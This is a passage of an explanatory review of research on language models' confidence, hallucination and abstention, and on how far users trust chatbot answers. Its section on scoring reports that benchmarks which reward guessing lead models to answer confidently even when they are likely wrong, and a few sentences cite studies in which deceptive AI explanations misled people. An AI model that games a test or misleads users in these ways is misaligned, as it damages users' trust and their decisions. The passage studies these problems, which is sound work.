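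Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. From this activity, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would later commit to that answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran changed the part of the activity specific to stated confidence, how often the model abstained also changed. A stated confidence of 95% may therefore be better evidence that the model won't withdraw its answer than that the answer is true.

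The results of Meyer and colleagues and of Kumaran may conflict less than they seem to. Models answer most easy trivia questions correctly, so their few wrong answers may stand out. In Kumaran's tests, the models without thinking got between 29% and 65% right, and there were far more plausible wrong answers that the confidence figures could fail to flag. Kumaran's study is much larger and covers more models, so it deserves more weight for difficult questions, where users most need a warning. Newer models may do better, but 99 trivia questions are not enough to show it.

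Training text about confidence may be one source of misleading confidence figures. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training text is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence figure. They then estimated which documents influenced the figure more by checking whether training on each document would change the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the figure.

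In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, documents about the question had more influence than text about confidence in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which they had less. In the 7-billion-parameter version the ratio was 1.42, so documents about the question had more influence. The method is approximate, and two ways of summarising the scores gave opposite results for the 13-billion model. Still, the results make it plausible that a model learns how people express certainty without learning when certainty is justified.

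### Whether confidence falls where coverage does

If a model's stated confidence fell whenever its training data covered a topic less well, users could judge an answer by that figure. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested something close to this with recommendations. Four models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4.6) received the last 30 items a person had used or bought and recommended ten more from the same catalogue, with a confidence figure from 0 to 100. The study used about 300 people's histories from each of three catalogues. A recommendation counted as a hit if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not it suited the person.

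| Catalogue | Entries | Hits | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 62,423 | 97–99% | too low in all four models |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 150,346 | 61–88% | too low in three, too high in one |
| Toys (Amazon) | 890,874 | 39–51% | too high in all four |

Ravikumar attributes this to coverage, since film titles appear all over the web, while the names of most toys rarely appear outside shop pages. The hit rate varied by 60 points across the 12 combinations of model and catalogue, but average confidence stayed between 67 and 86. Each model stayed close to its own usual level, about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral, whatever the catalogue.

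Ravikumar also split the people in each catalogue by whether an item held back from their history was popular. On Amazon, Mistral's hit rate was 52% for people whose held-back item was popular and 28% for the others. Claude's fell from 50% to 40%. Each model's average confidence was essentially the same for both groups. On Yelp, the calibration error rose slightly in three models and fell slightly in the fourth. The film catalogue had too few people with less popular held-back items to compare the groups.

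In this test, confidence was not lower where coverage was lower. Discarding the least confident recommendations barely helped, as the best cut-off Ravikumar tried reduced the share of missing items by 1.65 percentage points.

Three limitations weaken this result. The split uses the popularity of the held-back item, not of the items that the models recommended. A real toy can be missing from the catalogue. Most importantly, the models' stated confidence may have been about whether the person would like the item. Ravikumar thinks this is likely and tested a prompt that referred to the catalogue, but only on Yelp. Llama's average confidence rose from 75 to 86 and its hit rate from 87% to 98.5%. Claude's hit rate also rose, to 91%, but its confidence fell from 67 to 53, so more precise wording doesn't reliably fix the problem.

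A more direct but older test uses facts about people. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to name the parents of celebrities and to name the celebrity when given the parent. The second kind of question is rarer in training text.

| | Celebrity's parent | Parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58% | 13% |
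| Certain, by its own statement | 77% | 44% |
| Certain, by token probabilities | 61% | 7% |
| Wrong but certain, by its own statement | 29% | 31% |
| Wrong but certain, by token probabilities | 13% | 3% |

Here stated confidence fell on the less covered questions, but by less than accuracy did. Token probabilities fell much further. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which errors rise steadily as facts become less popular but confidence does not drop in proportion.

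Token probabilities also have a weakness, which Ni and colleagues traced to how famous the answer is. They asked six models from 2023 and 2024 who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. In 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's mistakes, the wrong answer was more famous than the right one. For example, a model that hasn't learned who directed an obscure film may name a famous director.

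For questions about films and songs, a wrong answer also tended to get a higher token probability if it often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. In GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after allowing for how famous the subject and the answer were. The effect was no weaker in the largest of three Qwen 2.5 models than in the smaller two. The effect disappeared for questions about basketball players, perhaps because hardly any articles connect a player with a city.

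Coverage can therefore inflate confidence in a wrong answer, but measuring coverage can also help correct that confidence. GPT-3.5's right answers about films appeared alongside the film in a median of nine Wikipedia articles, compared with two for its wrong answers. When Ni and colleagues combined such counts with token probabilities, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%, and calibration error fell from 36 points to 5. The rate at which confidence matched correctness also rose, from 77% to 84%. This rise is more informative than the drop in calibration error, which any adjustment based on known answers would reduce to some extent.

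This is the best evidence so far that coverage helps predict accuracy beyond what a model's own confidence predicts. But the counts measure the connection between the question and the answer given, which is narrower than how well known the subject is. The models are also old, and chatbot users don't see the confidence signal.

### Training models to give better figures

Since post-training seems to damage calibration, different post-training might repair it. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually rewards only correctness, so it doesn't correct overconfidence. The reward can also include a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. With this penalty, the model gets the highest reward on average by stating its true chance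 of being right.

Several recent methods train models to state their confidence. Meyer and colleagues mention LoVeC, from 2025, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) says that ConfTuner, also from 2025, fine-tunes a model with a target based on the Brier score.

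How well confidence training works on unfamiliar questions matters more than how well it works on familiar ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would know it, called P(IK) for "I know". The predictions were good on the kinds of task used in training. They partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material.

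Cacioli tested a simpler method on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, a small open model that gave almost every answer its maximum confidence. The model answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached 0.81, so that activity contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence didn't reflect. Cacioli collected ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted how many were right, and trained the model to state a confidence based on that count, rising in steps from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were.

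The first attempt, which Cacioli had registered in advance, failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, it used only questions on which the most common answer was right. Almost all of these had a target of 95%, so the model learned to state 95% every time. A second attempt, which was not part of the plan, used all 2,000 questions:

| | Before training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
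| Right answers, TriviaQA | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| AUROC, TriviaQA | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| AUROC, exam questions unlike the training set | 0.535 | not reported | 0.616 |

The improvement was large on the TriviaQA questions in the table, which were new to the model but of the same kind as those in training. A control with the targets shuffled among the questions showed no improvement. In practice, the trained model stated only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%, so it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still badly calibrated. It also got fewer questions right than before training.

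On exam questions from other fields, most of the improvement in AUROC disappeared. This result comes from one small model, and the successful version was an unplanned second try, so a larger model trained with a proper scoring rule may well do better. But the drop on unfamiliar questions agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022. If a model's confidence predicts its accuracy well on one kind of question, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so on another.

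## Why models answer questions they cannot answer

Models often answer questions they are likely to get wrong. If they abstained instead, users would have less need for confidence figures. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

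A model may lack an answer because its training data barely covers the topic, but that doesn't explain why it answers anyway. As OpenAI points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and post-training could teach it to. One explanation for why this often fails concerns the tests developers use, and another concerns what happens inside the model.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 365 people whose birthdays the model never learned. A model that always guesses a date gets about one right by luck and makes about 364 false statements, but it ranks higher than a model that always abstains, which scores 0.

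Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that scoring rules that favour guessing tend to produce models that guess, because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and designs. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but may still score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Letting models search doesn't remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

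OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got over three-quarters wrong. It still answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the effect on four models from 2025. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

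| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. Most users would probably welcome that. But on a test that counts only right answers, GPT-5's score falls from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to leave the check out.

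### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

Answering pays only when this is above zero, which happens when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t*, the test-writer sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

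*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. The usual scoring has no penalty, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

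India's engineering entrance exam uses penalties like this, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should build it into existing tests rather than create separate ones for hallucination. In an earlier version of the paper, OpenAI compares this with human exams, where students know the rules and can work out when a guess is worthwhile. A model that is told the penalty can likewise guess in one setting and abstain in another. When the question stated the scoring rule for both models, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

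Stating the penalty also removed the reason to reject the consistency check. The check raised the scores of all four models at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With no penalty, their scores also rose under a modified version, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### Objections to this account

The incentive is real, but the evidence that it causes hallucinations is indirect, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. Their best evidence is that models scored higher under a penalty of 1 when the question stated the penalty. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with no change to either model. So at least some of the guessing depends on what the question says about scoring.

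Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because models scored on the same public tests abstain at very different rates. In the same figures, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. A developer can evidently accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors.

With a stated penalty of 3, all four models had negative scores, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Each would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Stating a penalty doesn't help a model that misjudges its chance of being right, and models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. Training under such penalties might improve their judgement, but this experiment didn't test that.

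In ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model might learn to abstain only when a test question includes a penalty for wrong answers, and keep guessing when somebody asks about a village choir. The scheme also has no separate category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1974, but I'm not sure", which may be more useful than a flat answer or none.

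### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, have looked for what determines whether a model answers or abstains. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found patterns of activity in small open models that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. When they strengthened the pattern for unfamiliar names, the model declined questions about subjects it knew. When they strengthened the pattern for familiar names, it made up details about subjects it would otherwise have declined.

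In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of the model's activity makes it decline to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses that part. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the pattern for known names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

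The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. This could make answers about thinly covered details of famous people's lives more dangerous than answers about unknown people. A model may decline to say when an unknown schoolteacher founded a choir, yet give a price for a famous general's second horse because the general's name is familiar. Someone who trusted that answer more because the training data covers the general well would be making a similar mistake.

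Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the decision more directly in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models general questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions of each kind.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive result predicts that the model will answer. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

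This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did detect missing information. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find which parts of a model produce the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each part and trained all the dials together. They then applied pressure to turn every part on and, separately, to turn every part off. Parts that stayed on despite pressure to turn off promote answering, and parts that stayed off despite pressure to turn on promote abstaining. In the median model, these two groups made up only about 5% of all parts.

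The parts of a model that promote answering tend to act earlier than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model rightly abstained, the push towards answering built up through about the first 80% of its layers before the abstaining parts reversed it. When they were too weak to do so, the model answered. Moderately strengthening the abstaining parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but even multiplying their output by 1,000 didn't eliminate such answers.

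Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to make the decision from these parts. It chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. So the models contained information about whether they could answer, but they weren't using it well.

The two lines of research differ on what happens first. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, whereas in these open models the tendency to answer appears early. Differences in training could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only questions that nobody could answer from the information given, not wrong answers to answerable questions. Their results therefore don't show that a model detects when its training data lacks a fact that exists, such as the year the choir was founded.

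### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can know many facts and still guess whenever it doesn't know one. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no access to search and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

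Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1.

In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or was partly right on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, is therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, 68/(68 + 22), or about 76%, were still right.

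Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *r* is its percentage of right answers, then *r* − 0.11 × (100 − *r*) = 54, which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. It gave fewer right answers than Fable, but about 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. The table shows the same calculation for four models from the test's launch in November 2025.

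| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, of answers clearly right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | launch | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | launch | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | launch | 36% | 31% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | launch | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |

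The two versions aren't directly comparable because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which makes the newer models' lead more impressive. At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero.

For a user who has just received an answer, the last column is more useful than the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but its answers were slightly less likely to be right because it knew so little. The hallucination rate can even rise as a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20 errors out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

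Which of the two current models is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable's score would be 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Carbon's about 45. Fable scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Users face the same choice when they decide how sure they need to be.

Thinking about coverage should also help a user less with Carbon than with Fable, just as it helped less with GPT-4 than with Llama 2, which abstained less on obscure subjects. But in ordinary use, users don't usually tell the chatbot to answer only if confident, so even a model that does well on this test may guess more often than it did there.

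### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented subjects give a clear test of abstention, because a model can't have learned any facts about them. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. They counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

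Six small open models answered the full set. They hallucinated on 16% of questions about whether something exists but on 33% of questions about what it means. The second kind of question takes for granted that the thing is real, and the models often went along with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered about 1,000 terms and a similar number of names, showed the same difference for terms:

| Question to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hallucinations, invented terms | Hallucinations, invented names |
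|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 3% | 29% |
| What does it mean? | 35% | 29% |
| When did it originate? | 2% | 33% |
| Where did it originate? | 16% | 36% |

Asking first whether a thing exists would therefore help with terms but not with names of events or works. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since "Battle for" followed by a known name looks like the name of a real battle. That explanation would fit the research on name recognition, though Jung and Gonen didn't examine the models' internal activity.

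Averaged over all questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hallucinated 7% of the time, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 hallucinated 73% of the time. Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, models generally got better at declining to answer as they grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version hallucinated more than the 14-billion one on every kind of question. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated about half as often as the general model on questions about invented medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

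Few people ask about things that don't exist, but how models handle such questions probably indicates how they handle questions about rare subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, the rate at which models abstained on invented subjects correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare real subjects, but only at 0.32 with the rate on common ones. So a model that makes things up about an imaginary festival is also more likely to answer questions about an obscure real one, where it may not know the answer.

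These results have limits. Something missing from the text collection might still exist, particularly if people coined its name after 2023, when the collection ends. None of the models is newer than 2025. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly because the search finds nothing.

A reply that declines to answer a question can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 also made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 contained false claims or referred to things that don't exist. A user who reads "I can't find that festival, but you may mean this one" shouldn't assume that the suggestion is accurate.

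### Abstaining too much

Jackson and colleagues note that when AA-Omniscience began, a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth of 36, despite being useless. A low error rate therefore means little unless readers also know how many questions the model answered.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested for both mistakes by mixing answerable questions with ones that have no supported answer. These are three of their nine open models:

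| Model | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Right, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% | 48% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11% | 0.1% | 41% |

Qwen3-8B looks perfect on the unanswerable questions alone, but it also declined more than a third of the questions that had answers. Qwen3.5-9B was almost as cautious on the unanswerable questions and rarely abstained on the rest, so a model can abstain well without declining many answerable questions. As with Qwen3-8B, the models in PhantomBench that abstained most on invented subjects also tended to abstain more on common ones.

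The 36% figure overstates the harm from Qwen3-8B's caution, because some of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Kalai and colleagues' results allow a better estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. It normally got 37% of the SimpleQA questions right and abstained on about 33%. When instructed to always guess, it got 46% right. If it then answered everything, the extra 33 answers per 100 questions included about 9 right and 24 wrong. By the threshold rule, withholding them was worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points. Abstaining is excessive only when the answer was likely enough to be right to justify the risk.

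Models may also abstain often on artificial questions because of how the questions are worded. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on patterns of letters and words, and it separated their unanswerable questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" were more typical of the unanswerable ones. A model could have relied on the same cues, which wouldn't help it with a real question about an obscure festival. Rewording the instructions also changed the share of questions Llama 3 handled correctly, by as much as 16 percentage points.

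## How users decide whether to believe an answer

Models often answer questions they should decline, so users have to separate right answers from wrong ones themselves. Users who know the subject can compare the answer with what they know, but someone who asks when a village choir was founded usually knows too little to do this and has to rely on the answer's wording and any past experience with the chatbot.

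According to research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people weigh how accurate they think a system is against how sure they are of their own knowledge. They typically rely on it more when they think it is accurate, particularly on subjects they know little about. This is sensible if they are right about its accuracy, but they have little basis for judging it on an obscure subject.

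### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answer by reading its explanation. Their first experiment had four steps:

1. They asked GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and asked a small version of GPT-4o trivia questions from TriviaQA.
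2. They recorded each model's confidence, using the token probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia. They then picked about 350 questions per model, spread across high and low confidence.
3. They had the model write an explanation of each answer.
4. They showed 122 American adults 40 questions each, with the model's explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants didn't see the model's confidence.

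| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, users | AUROC, model | AUROC, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The term "calibration gap" comes from this study, which measures the gap by comparing the two calibration errors. The gap was wide for the multiple-choice questions, mainly because users were overconfident, and narrow for the trivia questions. In all three cases, users were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it to users. The users' AUROC of about 0.6 is no better than researchers have achieved by counting words in training data, though those tests used other questions and models.

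The choice of questions may have exaggerated users' overconfidence about GPT-4o. The model got 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the selected ones, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 percentage points too confident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got about half the questions right in both the larger sample and the selected set.

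Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the difference was not significant. Participants rated their own knowledge and most were not specialists, so real experts might do better.

### Length and expressions of doubt

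In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. Participants read that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, along with a long explanation, a short one or none. When there was no explanation, they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

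People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC, a measure of how well they could do this, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of accuracy.

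Hedging is useful only if the model does it more on answers that are likely to be wrong. The models in this experiment expressed whatever degree of doubt the prompt requested, and could produce matching reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model had to identify what they then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When it was told to write that it was unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

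In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Their average confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the system was more certain and 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct. Both differences are small, but people responded more to the system's certainty than to whether it was right.

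Other features of an answer can raise trust without making it more accurate. A study from the University of Waterloo and University College London found that people rate answers from AI systems as more credible than identical answers from humans, according to Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026). A conversational style also increases trust, even in false information, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. In a randomised trial described in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

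### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to hedges, a chatbot could help them by hedging only when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues used responses they had already collected to estimate this benefit. They kept only the responses to wording that matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

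In the remaining responses, users' calibration error was 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM 2 and 11.1 for GPT-4o, all lower than with ordinary explanations. Their AUROC rose to 0.69, 0.65 and 0.69, respectively. Matching the wording to the model's confidence therefore conveyed much of the information that ordinary explanations had not, though users' judgments still separated correct from incorrect answers less well than the models' own confidence did.

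These figures are somewhat optimistic because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 were still better than with ordinary explanations, with an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 20 points. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, had similar results.

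The participants saw a mixture of answers whose wording was often unrelated to the model's confidence. People who regularly used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence might learn to take those hedges more seriously, so the benefit could be larger in practice.

In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers but didn't make their own final choices more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Similarly, a warning about the choir's founding date is useful only to someone who can look it up elsewhere or leave it off the poster.

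Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than their token probabilities justify. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may make models more convincing than they should be. Or, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments didn't test either possibility.

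### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people decide whether to use a chatbot's answer, rather than how they rate it. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Some worked alone, while others could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

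Participants in one study consulted ChatGPT on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*. Their decisions to follow an answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. This is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found, even though people could in principle check many of these answers by working through the puzzle.

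PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who worked alone got about 46% of the questions right. With a chatbot available, they got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a chatbot's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands a specific task to a tool, as with a calculator. But following a chatbot without much scrutiny can still be a reasonable policy. In this experiment, a right answer raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 15. If those effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy *a*, access to it would help on balance when

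25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) > 0

which means when *a* is above 37.5%. Most current chatbots would pass that test easily on common questions, but may not on long-tail facts. The problem is that people follow the chatbot almost as readily when it is wrong.

Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident in their answers, even though it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). But AI advice doesn't always raise confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with help from an AI system that sometimes deceived them. Their accuracy fell considerably when it did, while their confidence was almost the same with or without AI. In both studies, people did not lose confidence when they were misled.

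Participants were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or were less inclined to think problems through. These are correlations, and the experiments didn't establish what made people defer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that Shaw and Nave did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features were responsible.

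### Giving up on "I don't know"

People, like models, can decline to answer when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when they have AI advice. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a model would be likely to make up an answer.

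The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun. In the first experiment, participants could send it each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. For the other four, the researchers used three recorded answers to each question and picked one at random. Participants saw it only if they asked, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

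| | "I don't know" | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

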